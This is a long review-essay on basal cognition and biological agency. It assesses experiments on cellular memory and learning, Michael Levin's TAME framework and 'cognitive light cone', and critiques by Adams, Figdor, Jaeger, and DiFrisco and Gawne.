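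A perturbation test, which blocks or alters the usual route to a supposed goal, could distinguish between the two explanations. An experimenter could let one cell escape the irritant by bending, and give a second cell the same doses at the same times whatever it did. If both cells moved through the sequence at the same doses, accumulated irritation would explain the order. If the second cell moved on sooner because bending brought no relief, its behaviour would depend on whether its actions worked, which would be much better evidence of a goal.

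Sims's complaint is instead that *Stentor* doesn't meet carmine or polystyrene in a pond, so neither experiment shows what the behaviour is normally a response to, or whether the cell ever runs through the whole sequence in nature. He recommends observing an organism where it lives, noting what regularly affects its survival, and building an experiment around the few factors that seem most relevant. His examples include a marine bacterium that tracks swimming algae and a slime mould that farms red yeast. The advice is sensible, but artificial stimuli have an advantage for studying goals because, as with the two-legged goat, selection can't have shaped the details of the response in advance.

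### Memory and simple learning

Whether cells remember depends on how strictly memory is defined. Baluška and Levin define it as a change in internal structure, caused by experience and specific to the stimulus, that alters how the system will respond in future. Methylation plausibly qualifies, but so does the hardening of a paper clip where it is bent, which changes how the metal responds to the next bend. The definition is useful for finding candidates, but a cell can satisfy it without doing anything very cognitive.

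Yeast provides a better case, which Baluška and Levin also describe. A budding yeast cell that detects the pheromone of a possible mate stops dividing and grows towards it. If it fails to reach a partner within a certain time, it resumes dividing and no longer stops for the pheromone. Biologists have traced this memory to a protein called Whi3, which stays in the mother cell when it divides. The memory is about a particular kind of event, it lasts, and it changes a decision that affects the cell's reproduction. Baluška and Levin remark that research on yeast may be ahead of research on the brain in identifying the physical basis of a specific memory.

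Habituation is a weakening of the response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. In 2016 Boisseau and colleagues reported it in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei that spreads over the forest floor and grows large enough to see. Such a cell might show habituation by hesitating less each time it crosses a bitter but harmless chemical to reach food. A weaker response alone does not establish learning, because the cell might be exhausted or its receptors might have stopped working. To exclude exhaustion, an experimenter can test whether the cell still avoids a different unpleasant chemical. The old response should also return after a rest. Even then, habituation is close to adaptation in *E. coli*. The main difference is that the effect of habituation lasts between encounters with the stimulus.

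Students remember more from several short lessons than from one long lesson of the same total length. Psychologists call this the massed-spaced effect, and in 2024 Kukushkin and colleagues reported it in human cells that are not neurons. A cell shows the effect if separate pulses of a chemical signal produce a stronger or longer-lasting response than the same amount of exposure in one block. This pattern is more demanding than habituation because the response depends on the timing of the exposure as well as its amount.

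The result less clearly supports the claim that learning came before neurons. Human non-neural cells carry the same genes as human neurons, and both evolved for hundreds of millions of years in animals with brains. The relevant machinery might have evolved for use in neurons and also be present in other cells. Showing that it is older would require finding it in organisms whose ancestors never had neurons.

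The effect may also require only a few interacting genes. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, the massed-spaced effect and sensitisation, in which a response grows stronger with repetition. Supporters of basal cognition can welcome this because a small circuit could easily have arisen early in evolution. But it also helps critics, because if so few genes can produce a pattern that psychologists associate with learning, the pattern alone is weak evidence for anything further, such as a cell knowing something about its surroundings.

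### Association and anticipation

In associative learning, an animal learns to connect two events that have occurred together. Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at a sound because food had followed it. Associative learning in a cell would go considerably beyond chemotaxis and habituation, which adjust a response to one signal. The cell would use a neutral signal to prepare for something else, and which signal it used would depend on its own history.

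The evidence for associative learning in single cells is much weaker. Sims lists reports of "associative-like" learning in amoebae and of *Paramecium* learning to tell two conditions apart. In 2021 Gershman and colleagues viewed such experiments favourably while Loy and colleagues were sceptical, and researchers still dispute whether the results replicate. False positives are easy to get. A harmful stimulus may make a cell react more strongly to everything for a while, including the supposedly neutral signal, which is sensitisation rather than association. Training can also leave chemicals in the water that later attract or repel cells. The standard precaution is to give a second group of cells both stimuli equally often but never together. An effect counts as association only if it is larger in the cells that received the stimuli together.

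*On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) summarises the objection of Loy and colleagues more broadly, as the claim that there is no irrefutable evidence that "learning" and "memory" in organisms without neurons resemble what cognitive scientists study under those names. Irrefutable evidence is too high a standard for any experimental science. A more ordinary standard would be that several laboratories obtain the effect with the proper control group, and it is reasonable to withhold belief in single-cell association until then.

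In January 2026, Mueller, Martin and colleagues published *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*. Anticipation would be a significant result, because the cell would be preparing for an event that hasn't happened yet. A simple alternative explanation is that the regular stimulus has synchronized an internal rhythm, which many cells have, just as daylight resets the human body clock. A synchronized cell would change its movement at the right moment even if the stimulus were left out. Omitting an expected event is therefore a necessary test of anticipation but not a sufficient one. Varying the interval widely would also help, since an internal rhythm can usually follow only intervals near its own period.

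### Does cognition need representations?

The philosopher Frederick Adams objects to the programme at a more basic level, arguing that cognition requires mental states that represent the world and that a representation must be able to be wrong. A person can believe that there is milk in the fridge when there is none. Smoke does not represent fire in this sense, because when it comes from a smoke machine, only an observer who infers a fire is mistaken. Adams also requires intensionality, which means that it matters how a thing is represented. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. According to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, Adams regards the study of cognition in bacteria as harmful to both biology and cognitive science.

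Chemotaxis shows how hard it is to establish what a cell represents, if anything. When an attractant lowers receptor activity, one could say that the cell represents nearby food, the attractant, a falling number of active receptors, or nothing. A bacterium that swims to a useless attractant is in error if the signal means "food", but not if it means "attractant". The chemistry is the same on every reading, so we can't use it to decide which is right. A defender of cellular representation could appeal to evolution and say that the signal is for finding food because that is why selection preserved it. This allows for error, but it makes the bacterium's mistake depend on its ancestors. It also doesn't yet show that a cell can represent the same thing in two ways, as Oedipus did when he thought of Jocasta and of his mother without knowing they were the same person.

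Defenders of basal cognition mostly reply that Adams is wrong to require representations. Lyon and Cheng recall that in 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Intelligence without representation*, blamed the field's lack of progress on its reliance on inner representations. If cognitive scientists disagree about whether their subject needs representations, Adams can't take the requirement for granted. Keijzer offers a different account, meant to cover both bacteria and humans, in which cognition consists of the systematic ways that a living system uses structures, processes and outside events to maintain its metabolism.

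Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims doubt that a definition will settle this argument. They compare the search for a "mark of the cognitive" to fighting the Hydra, because each proposed criterion leads to demands for more. They prefer to start from evolution and ask how far back the processes that cognitive scientists already study can be traced. This is good advice for laboratory research, but it doesn't fully remove the need for a definition, since researchers have to recognise a process as the same one before they can trace it back.

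Adams's objection matters more for goals than for the word "cognition". Okasha suggested that real goal-directed processes might all involve an inner representation of the end state. *E. coli* doesn't meet that standard. Biologists understand its mechanism almost completely, and it has a setpoint for its own activity but no known representation of the place it is drifting towards. One can conclude either that the bacterium doesn't have the goal of reaching food or that some goals need no representation. The experiments described here don't settle which is right, but they do rule out the idea that sensing, memory and feedback are enough to produce a represented goal.

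### The same capacity or the same word

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that we cannot attribute a function found in one lineage to another without regard to the mechanisms that perform it. In Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims's summary, she grants that the same mathematical models, including models of feedback control, may fit the flexible behaviour of both cells and animals. But these models leave out how the behaviours are related, both in evolution and in concept. For example, the same integral equation describes both methylation in *E. coli* and the cruise control of a car. This shows that they solve a similar problem in a similar way, but it gives no reason to credit either with something that human minds do.

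Biologists handle this problem in anatomy by distinguishing homology from convergence. A bat's wing and a human arm are homologous because both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor. A bat's wing and a fly's wing are convergent because they do the same job but evolved separately. If memory in bacteria and memory in animals also evolved separately, studying bacteria can show what any memory has to do, but not where animal memory came from.

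The programme's historical claim needs evidence of a known mechanism, shared with neurons, in an organism that never had them. The best experiments in this section each provide only part of this. The mechanism of bacterial chemotaxis is known exactly, and bacteria never had neurons, but animals do not form memories by adjusting bacterial chemoreceptors with CheR and CheB. The human cells that show the massed-spaced effect probably share machinery with neurons, but they come from an animal with a brain.

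Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims think the history of evolutionary developmental biology gives reason to be patient with research on basal cognition. In the 1960s the biologist Ernst Mayr thought it futile to look for the same genes in distantly related animals, but in the 1980s researchers found that Hox genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail in fruit flies, exist across many animal groups. Research on cognition could produce a similar surprise. But they point out that "toolkit" means different things in the two fields. In developmental biology it refers to shared genes that researchers had found and could use to explain body plans, whereas in basal cognition it refers to a list of capacities that researchers still have to explain. The discovery of Hox genes also raised a new question, why animals with such similar genes look so different, without overturning evolutionary theory. They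 expect basal cognition likewise to become a normal part of comparative research without transforming cognitive science.

Evidence bearing on Figdor's objection could come from choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals. They live as single cells, sometimes in colonies, and Lyon and Cheng note that they respond to chemicals, light and touch. If choanoflagellates, sponges and neurons stored the effects of experience with the same molecules, and comparison of their genes showed that they had inherited this ability from a common ancestor, then "memory" would refer to the same inherited ability in all three.

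## Levin's framework: agency at every scale

Figdor would have biologists compare mechanisms before saying that two systems share a capacity, whereas Levin asks what an experimenter can do with a system. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) treats a statement such as "this tissue has a goal" as a hypothesis that methods made for goal-seeking systems will control the tissue with less knowledge and effort than altering its parts would take. Levin calls this a variant of the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour. On Levin's view, we cannot determine how much agency a system has from what it is made of or whether it evolved.

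### From rewiring a clock to giving reasons

Levin arranges systems along a spectrum of persuadability, according to which kind of intervention works best on each. Changing how a mechanical clock runs requires altering its parts, which takes detailed knowledge of them. Changing what a thermostat does requires knowing how to change the setpoint, but not how the heater will bring the room there. A trainer can change a rat's behavior with rewards and punishments, without finding a setpoint or knowing how the rat's brain produces the change. People are at the far end of the spectrum, and a good argument may change their plans and values.

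Training a system can take far less work than controlling its parts directly. Pigeons, for example, can learn to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer working from the bottom up would have to read the bird's visual neurons, sort the videos, and drive other neurons until the bird walked to the right button. A trainer needs only rewards, and people trained animals for thousands of years without knowing how brains work.

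An observer can overestimate or underestimate a system's agency. Crediting a thermostat with hopes doesn't help anyone control it, and treating a pigeon as clockwork means giving up an easy way to control it for an impossible one. Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, hold that overestimating agency is no worse than underestimating it. Whether that is true depends on the case, as the *Portia* spiders and their simple steering rule show.

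Experiments can help show where a tissue belongs on the spectrum. If researchers can change the shape a tissue builds only by altering its genes or directing its cells group by group, it belongs near the clock. If a brief signal changes the shape without altering the genes, and the tissue keeps restoring the new shape after injury, it resembles a thermostat after someone has turned the dial. Levin thinks flatworms that regrow two heads after a brief electrical disturbance fit this description. To place a tissue near the rat, researchers would have to reward it for growing in a certain way and find that it then grew that way more often.

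In 2022 Levin predicted that tissues could be trained, and his laboratory was still testing this. Levin and Resnik now write that cells, tissues and even the molecular pathways inside cells can be trained. But the studies they cite on conditioning in gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, used computer models. A convincing experiment on living tissue would need the control suggested earlier for *Stentor*. A second tissue would receive the same nutrients at the same times as the first, however it grew, to check whether the "reward" was simply feeding the growth.

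Levin and Resnik also judge a description by the ratio of results to effort. One of their examples is a frog's leg that regrew over a year and a half after a treatment in the first 24 hours. This ratio is weaker evidence of competence than it looks. A few seconds of winding makes a music box play a whole tune, but the music box still belongs with the clock because it can't play the right note when a pin breaks. Levin and Resnik in effect accept this when they say that complexity is not enough and that only experiments that disturb a system can reveal its competence.

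### The cognitive light cone

Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the extent in space and time of the largest goal that a system can pursue. He borrows the term from relativity, where the light cone of an event contains everything that could have influenced the event and everything that it could influence. He uses the concept to compare very different systems on one diagram. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* explains that this is needed because most measures of intelligence suit one kind of animal, which makes it hard to compare even an octopus with a dog.

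The cone describes how far a system's goals reach, not how far it can sense. A camera can register light from a distant star, but nothing it does is aimed at changing the star. For a single cell that keeps its own acidity steady, the cone is about as wide as the cell and barely extends into the future. A bacterium that follows a chemical gradient has a slightly larger cone because it compares the present with the recent past.

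A regrowing salamander leg would have a cone as wide as the leg, spanning the weeks of regrowth. A tissue's cone may also extend far into the past. If a deer's antler is wounded one year, an extra branch can grow at the same place in later years, even though the deer has shed the wounded antler. Levin infers that cells in the scalp retain the location of the wound for months.

A rat remembers more and can plan a little, but it can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months. People can work toward goals for the planet that extend beyond their own lifetimes.

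These sizes depend on how one describes the goal. Suppose a squirrel buries a nut in October and eats it in February. Its cone extends over four months if the goal is to have food in winter, but only over minutes if the goal is to get nuts into the ground. Bourrat and Barron make the same point about a cheetah, whose goal could equally well be described as catching prey or producing offspring. An experiment might help to choose between the descriptions of the squirrel's goal. One could empty its stores in November and see whether it gathers more, since Levin and Resnik count a state as within the cone if it can prompt corrective action.

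It is harder to draw a cone for the salamander. If its leg regrows by local rules, with each cell correcting only its immediate surroundings, there are many tiny cones and none the size of a leg. Drawing a large cone around the leg therefore assumes we already know what the tissue stores.

### How coupled cells might share a goal

*The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* proposes that evolution led from simple homeostasis, through memory and anticipation, to goals that belong to a whole system, and that the range over which a system measures and predicts grew along the way. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) explains how connections between cells could produce this growth.

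All cells have ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through the cell's membrane and so help to set its voltage. Most cells also have gap junctions, channels that let current and small molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. In an isolated cell, the feedback loop's measurement, setpoint and correction all concern that cell alone. Levin argues that when gap junctions connect cells, all three can extend over the network. Nothing about a molecule that arrives through a gap junction indicates which cell it came from, so a cell may respond to its neighbour's problem as if it were its own.

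Suppose two cells each pump in a substance until they measure a level of 10. One is at 6 and the other at 10. While they are separate, only the first cell pumps. If a channel opens between them and the levels even out, both cells measure 8 and both pump. The second cell now helps make up a shortage that began in the first.

This shows how coupling can make cells share work, but a leg also needs differences between cells, with bone in one place and skin in another, and simple coupling removes those differences. Levin notes that many ion channels and gap junctions are sensitive to voltage, which could allow a network to strengthen some differences and keep them. This doesn't yet explain how the differences would specify a leg.

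Levin gives stress a similar role in binding cells together. He uses the term to mean a system's response to being away from its setpoint. He suggests that an organ forming in the wrong place might send out stress signals, which surrounding cells can reduce by moving aside. These cells would help correct the organ's position without any information about where it should be.

Levin's clearest example of a goal or memory that belongs to a whole is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Skin cells in the paw touch the lever and cells in the gut receive the food, but no single cell has both experiences. The memory that links them must therefore belong to the rat, or at least to a large network within it. However, the rat's brain makes this link, so the example shows that a memory can belong to a collective, but not that gap junctions between skin or muscle cells could produce one.

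Levin reads cancer as this process in reverse. In a table of parallels between psychology and development, he matches forgetting with the loss of information about the target morphology, which leads to cancer. On this reading, a cell that loses its connections to the network has a cognitive light cone no bigger than itself. It then grows and divides as a single-celled organism would, and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. The cell need not have become more selfish to do this, because the self it serves is now smaller.

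If lost coupling causes cancer, restoring the right electrical communication should sometimes prevent a tumour even in cells that still carry a cancer-causing gene. Levin and Resnik cite experiments on frog embryos in which gap junctions and the voltage of distant cells influenced whether such genes produced tumours. These results support the claim that communication matters in cancer, but they are weaker evidence that healthy tissue has a goal, because it could also be that neighbouring cells restrain growth and tumours appear when the restraint fails. A tumour whose cells remained fully coupled to healthy tissue would count against Levin's account, at least as a general theory of cancer.

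### Parts that accept a loss

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, the computer scientist Richard Watson proposes that a whole is more of an agent than its parts when the parts forgo short-term gains and so reach greater long-term ones. This criterion does not refer to an observer's tools.

For example, suppose four cells can each be in state 0 or state 1, and each scores points for matching the others. A and B score 3 points each when they match one another, and so do C and D. When cells from different pairs match, each scores 1 point. At the start, A and B are in state 0 and C and D are in state 1, so every cell scores 3.

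If A switches to state 1, it loses 3 points and gains 2. A cell that switches only for an immediate gain will therefore stay in its current state, and so will the other three. But if A switches anyway, B's score drops to 0, and B can raise it to 5 by switching too. All four cells then score 5.

A doesn't have to foresee this. Watson suggests that experience can change the connections between parts so that the whole finds better solutions. Suppose the connections between the pairs become stronger, and A responds as if those matches were worth 2 points each. Switching now appears to gain 4 points and lose 3, so A switches at once, although by the original scores it still takes a temporary loss. The system stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections rather than in any single cell.

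Levin similarly says that a larger system changes the options open to its parts, so that they can follow simple local rules and still serve the larger goal. He also counts the ability to move away from a goal temporarily as a mark of intelligence, as when a dog walks away from food to go round the fence in front of it.

Watson's criterion excludes the ball in a bowl, which never climbs out of a dip to reach a lower one. But shaking the bowl could throw the ball out of a shallow dip by chance, so the criterion should also require a system to find the better state more often than random disturbance would. The result also depends on what counts as a gain. In the example, gains are measured in points, but in a real tissue a biologist would have to choose between energy, survival, growth and other measures, and that choice could affect whether the tissue meets the criterion.

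### Can an ascription be wrong, and can a goal be a cause?

Even if agency depends on what works for an observer, the observer can be wrong about it. Levin gives the example of a thermos flask. Someone might suppose that the flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, but this is a poor hypothesis because thermodynamics explains the flask better and a theory of its mind would not help anyone make better flasks. However, a single failure to reach a goal does not show that a system lacks that goal. Levin and Resnik say that an embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it dies early.

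Levin and Resnik call the detection of agency fallible and empirical, but also observer-dependent and "not objective". These descriptions are hard to reconcile. A clumsy trainer who concludes that a pigeon can't learn is wrong about the pigeon, since a better trainer would succeed. Similarly, a lock may defeat one burglar and not another, but how hard it is to pick depends on its pins. Levin's hypothesis makes more sense as a claim about which tools would work for a skilled user, which is more objective than Levin and Resnik allow. It still depends partly on observers, because new technology could make it easier to steer a pigeon's neurons than to train the pigeon, even though pigeons had not changed.

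Whether a goal is a cause is a separate question, which successful control answers only in some cases. If a biologist could find and rewrite a setting in a tissue, as one can in a thermostat, that would be evidence that the setting is a real cause, whoever did the experiment. Successful prediction is not enough, as Okasha's example of egg-eating honeybees shows. Levin and Resnik don't address this difference between control and prediction when they say that a goal exists whenever goal-based tools give good prediction and control.

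Levin and Resnik move between a pragmatist position and a realist one. They say "Ours is a pragmatist claim" and describe statements about cognition as hypotheses about the best way to interact with a system. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin advises against hiring an orthopaedic surgeon who doubts that the body is a mechanical machine, or a psychotherapist who believes that it is. On this view, each description is right for a certain job. But Levin and Resnik also write that some systems really have "causally potent higher levels", which do work that their parts do not. They add that if the tools of behavioural science lead to fruitful research on biofilms or plant roots, scientists must consider these systems "bona fide subjects" of that science.

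Bourrat and Barron call Levin's work a prime example of unclear language about goals. They are surprised that Dennett co-wrote one of Levin's more realist-sounding essays, since Dennett usually justified talk of goals by its usefulness in prediction.

Levin and Resnik defend the higher level by comparing it with software. A computer's electrons obey Maxwell's equations, but nobody would conclude that algorithms don't exist or try to debug a program by tracking electrons. The comparison is good, and it also shows what evidence they need. We know that a program makes a difference because we can change it without changing the hardware and get a predictably different result. The realist claim is plausible where biologists can do the same to a tissue, but elsewhere the evidence supports only the pragmatist claim.

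Their other defence is that the framework leads to discoveries. They argue that molecular biologists can explain many of Levin's results afterwards, but that knowledge of the molecules did not lead anyone to look for those results. This is a reason to keep using the framework in the laboratory, but a weaker reason to think it true, because useful ideas can come from anywhere. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail.

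### Gradualism and the dinosaur that could not fly

Levin argues from gradualism that we should look for agency at every scale. Every person began as a single cell, and every animal descends from microbes. Neither history contains a point at which a creature without any cognition suddenly became, or gave birth to, one with true cognition. Engineers can also combine living tissue and machinery in any proportion. A person with a brain implant might be 95 per cent human and 5 per cent machine, and a robot with some human brain cells might be the reverse, but no percentage between them is an obvious place to draw a line. Levin concludes that we should ask how much cognition a system has, and of what kind, rather than whether it really has any.

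The first part of this argument is convincing, but the conclusion goes beyond it, because a property can appear gradually without every ancestor having had a small amount of it. DiFrisco and Gawne's analogy is that wingless dinosaurs did not fly even to a small degree. Yet birds evolved from dinosaurs by small steps, and there may be no animal that everyone would agree was the first to fly.

Levin would reply that complex abilities must have evolved from simpler versions. He calls simple homeostatic circuits the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, and compares his unification with Newton's use of gravity to explain both falling objects and the Moon's motion. But a precursor need not be a simpler version of what came later. Feathers kept dinosaurs warm before they were used for flight, and insulation is not a simple form of flight. The comparison with Newton works better for lift, the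 upward force of moving air. A running dinosaur's feathered arms might produce a little lift, and the same equations would apply to a bird. Error correction could be to cognition what lift is to flight. If so, Levin may be right that thermostats and people share something important, but wrong to call it cognition in both.

Levin's texts are also inconsistent about how far down the continuum goes. In 2022 he wrote that a minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics. With Resnik, he denies panpsychism, the view that mind is present in all matter, and says that a system needs at least persistence and plasticity to have any intelligence. By that standard a thermostat qualifies and a piece of granite does not. This position is sensible, but it implies that some things have no intelligence, so Levin can't object to a critic merely for drawing a line.

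### Jaeger's objection

The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger attacked the framework in a 2024 essay, "Why TAME is lame". According to Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), a reply by a philosopher sympathetic to Levin, Jaeger's basic criticism is that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Jaeger also thinks that Levin's experimental work presupposes a particular metaphysics. Footnotes2Plato answers that Levin attributes mind only where doing so helps make predictions, and that his laboratory's results make the bioelectric hypothesis worth testing further.

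Levin and Resnik's position gives another answer to the first charge. They say that bioelectricity is a convenient example but not the only thing with the properties that interest them, and that the framework doesn't depend on any one set of experiments. If bioelectric signals turned out to matter less than Levin believes, the framework would survive as a general idea but lose much of its evidence. On metaphysics, the realist passages give Jaeger some support.

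According to The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, Jaeger holds that living beings must continually regenerate themselves and judge what matters for staying alive, which artificial intelligence does not and cannot do. His view of agency is close to Moreno and Mossio's organisational approach, and under it a thermostat would not be an agent, though Levin and Resnik count it as a simple one.

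Levin responds to views of this kind by asking which living things really care about anything. People disagree about fish, single cells and mitochondria (parts of our cells that descend from free-living bacteria), so he doubts that there is a line to find. But disagreement about where a line falls doesn't show that no line exists. His hybrid robots don't show that either. A robot with living cells would meet Jaeger's criterion only if the whole system regenerated itself, whatever its percentage of living material, and two robots with the same number of cells could differ in that.

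## The case that selection and mechanism are enough

Walsh, Levin and Jaeger disagree about which systems are agents, but they all think biology needs the concept of agency. In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, and his colleague Richard Gawne argue that it doesn't. They mainly criticize Sultan, Moczek and Walsh's concept of agency, which they understand as a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that all organisms have, with or without a nervous system. They think feedback mechanisms, which work at several scales and evolve by natural selection, explain the same facts better.

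### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Biological goal-directedness is adaptation, and natural selection explains it.
2. Cognitive goal-directedness requires mental representations of goals, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have.
3. Yeast, ferns and mammals share no further kind of goal-directedness.
4. Therefore, a general concept of biological agency has nothing left to explain.

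The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of agency has to reject at least one of them.

The first premise rests on the standard account of adaptation, in which natural selection leads organisms to behave in ways that promote survival and reproduction. On this view, an organism's "goals" are the outcomes that raise its inclusive fitness, such as finding a mate or fighting off an infection. Inclusive fitness counts both the organism's own reproduction and its effect on its relatives' reproduction. DiFrisco and Gawne don't claim that every trait is an adaptation, because mutation, chance and developmental constraints also affect evolution.

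Selection can explain an animal's goals even when pursuing them does the animal no good. Some insects lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. They do this only because selection favoured laying eggs on surfaces that looked like water, which in the past usually were water. Their surroundings now include glass and cars, so they sometimes lay their eggs in the wrong place.

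In the breeding season, the male antechinus, a small marsupial, mates so frantically that he develops anaemia and internal bleeding, and he dies soon afterwards. Males that experimenters keep from mating live longer. This is a problem for Sultan, Moczek and Walsh, whose definition of a goal refers to "adaptive responses". They need to say whether this mating is adaptive, though it looks disastrous for the individual. DiFrisco and Gawne say that the only way to decide is to find out whether males that behave like this leave more offspring than males that don't. This is a good reply to anyone who identifies goals by what seems beneficial. However, counting offspring today measures present fitness, and the insects on the car bonnets show that present fitness can differ from what selection favoured in the past. To apply the first premise strictly, a biologist would also need evidence about the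 species' history.

The second premise allows for goals that have little to do with fitness, such as winning at chess. People can invent such goals, and a researcher can ask them what they are trying to do. DiFrisco and Gawne think that, without such reports, attributing a goal unrelated to fitness is arbitrary. This seems too strict. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, and a psychologist then makes the rat ill after it eats that food somewhere else. If the rat presses less often once it is back at the lever, before it has tasted the food there again, this is evidence that it was pressing to get the food. The example adds a way to find out about cognitive goals, but rats have complex nervous systems, so it gives no reason to attribute such goals to ferns.

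### A new name or a hidden psychology

The argument depends most on its third premise, which DiFrisco and Gawne support with a dilemma. Suppose someone says a bacterium is an agent whose goal is to find food. If the goals attributed to agents always match those attributed on the basis of natural selection, "agency" is a new name for adaptation. If the goals differ, defenders of agency have to show how the concept leads to different predictions, and DiFrisco and Gawne find none in the defenders' work. They suspect that "agency" seems to mean more than "adaptation" because it uses ideas from psychology.

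Their evidence for this is partly linguistic. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh describe agency as a capacity of organisms to participate in their own development. It makes sense to say that patients should participate in their own treatment, because doctors could treat them without consulting them. But an organism's development is just the organism going through the stages of its life, so it is hard to see how it could fail to participate. The wording implies someone who makes choices about the process, and nobody has found anything like that in an alga. On a more charitable reading, "participate" means that what the organism does affects how it develops, as when a beetle larva works over its ball of dung. But then the claim is about causes inside and outside the organism, which developmental biologists study anyway.

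A second objection is that explaining behavior by goals can be circular. If a stem cell turns into a muscle cell, one could say that this was its goal, but one could say the same about dying if the cell had died instead. Neither statement explains anything when the outcome is the only evidence for the goal. Saying that a wound heals because the body aims to heal doesn't explain why some wounds fail to heal. A mechanistic account of the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new tissue can identify the step that failed.

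This objection succeeds against anyone who infers a goal from a single event and then uses the goal to explain that event. It is weaker against Walsh, whose counterfactuals cover conditions the experimenter may not yet have tried. A biologist who predicts from the goal that a wound will close by an unusual route when the usual one is blocked runs a real risk of being wrong. But DiFrisco and Gawne also argue, following Okasha, that many different goals fit the same behaviour. If persistence and plasticity were the only test, for instance, death would count as a goal of every animal.

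Natural selection helps to pick out the right goal, but it often leaves several candidates. In cheetahs, it favoured both catching prey and producing offspring, so it can't settle which of these is "the" goal of a chase. Those who think selection picks out the right goal therefore still have to choose between descriptions of it, as do defenders of organismal agency.

### Mechanism without reductionism

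Defenders of agency often argue that mechanistic biology is too narrow because it explains everything from molecules upwards. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that this confuses mechanism with molecular reductionism, the view that only molecules and genes have causal effects. In their sense, researchers explain a system mechanistically when they take it apart, disturb its parts and properties, and use the results to work out how it behaves. The parts and properties can be at any scale.

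In a nerve cell, ion channels change the cell's voltage, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. This is downward causation, in which a property of the whole cell affects its molecules, but physiologists explain it without calling the voltage an agent. Similarly, the stiffness of a tissue in an embryo affects which genes are active in its cells, and those genes affect the stiffness. A mechanism can also include a cell's surroundings, as when signals from nearby tissue determine what a stem cell becomes.

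If a pattern of voltages across a flatworm determines how many heads it grows, Levin and Resnik would count this as a higher level acting as a cause. It would also be a mechanism in DiFrisco and Gawne's sense, because experimenters can change the pattern and see what follows. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept every such result without accepting that the worm's tissue is an agent. They reject the claim that an organism "as a whole" controls its parts, because no experiment can disturb the whole without changing some particular part or property, and the result is evidence about that part or property.

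They treat choice in the same way. *E. coli* prefers glucose, and switches on the genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. They prefer to call the cell multistable, meaning that it has more than one attractor and can move between them, rather than say that it decides what to eat. A thin layer of liquid heated from below is also multistable, because its currents can settle into different patterns. If switching were enough for agency, the liquid would have it. A defender of agency might answer that the bacterium's switch suits the available food, whereas the liquid's new pattern doesn't suit anything. That difference is real, but natural selection is the obvious explanation for it.

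### What the replies leave standing

The science writer Philip Ball accuses them of a category error. In his view, they attack agency as if it were a rival to other explanations, when it is a phenomenon that needs explaining. Nobody would stop using the word "photosynthesis" just because they could describe the absorption of light and the movement of electrons instead. Ball also replaces "goal-directedness" with "appetite" in their first premise, which becomes the claim that hunger is equivalent to adaptation because selection favoured it. That claim implies that hunger is useful, but doesn't explain how an animal's brain produces it or what a hungry animal will do.

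The rewritten sentence does show that "is adaptation" is a careless phrase, because selection can explain why foxes chase hares without being the same thing as the chase. But the correction weakens DiFrisco and Gawne's argument less than Ball thinks, because they use mechanism, not selection, to explain how a behaviour works. Ball himself says that evolution introduces goals, so he doesn't dispute the first premise as a claim about where goals come from. He objects that the second premise restricts the word "cognitive" by definition. He overstates DiFrisco and Gawne's view when he says that they reserve cognition for humans, since they allow that some other animals may have it.

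Ball disagrees mainly with the third premise. He thinks the same general questions about how organisms weigh information, sustain a pursuit and choose between conflicting goals apply to very different organisms. For example, a hungry fox may ignore a hare because it is guarding its cubs. Whatever the fox does could be called adaptive, so we can't predict its choice from adaptation alone. Ball suggests that a theory of agency could explain how organisms combine such factors.

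Ball compares the fox with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, which he describes as pursuing a bacterium by means of feedback between sensing and movement. But a phage can't swim, and it drifts until it bumps into a bacterium. A white blood cell, which crawls after bacteria by following their chemical traces, would have been a better example. The mistake lends some support to a warning in DiFrisco and Gawne's paper. They recall a film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, in which viewers saw two triangles and a circle chasing and helping one another. Ball replies that the viewers were right to detect a purpose and wrong only about where it was, because Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to tell a story. That is true of the film, but it doesn't apply to the phage, because nobody designed its path.

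The comparison with photosynthesis also has a weakness. Plant scientists know the main steps of photosynthesis and can measure it, for instance by the carbon dioxide a leaf takes up in the light, but biologists have no comparable accepted measure of agency. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter, who both favour the concept of agency, say that it needs a proper theory. It would have to explain how organisms set their goals, whether anything in their molecules or nerves represents those goals, and how to measure different kinds of agency. The essay concedes that no such theory exists yet.

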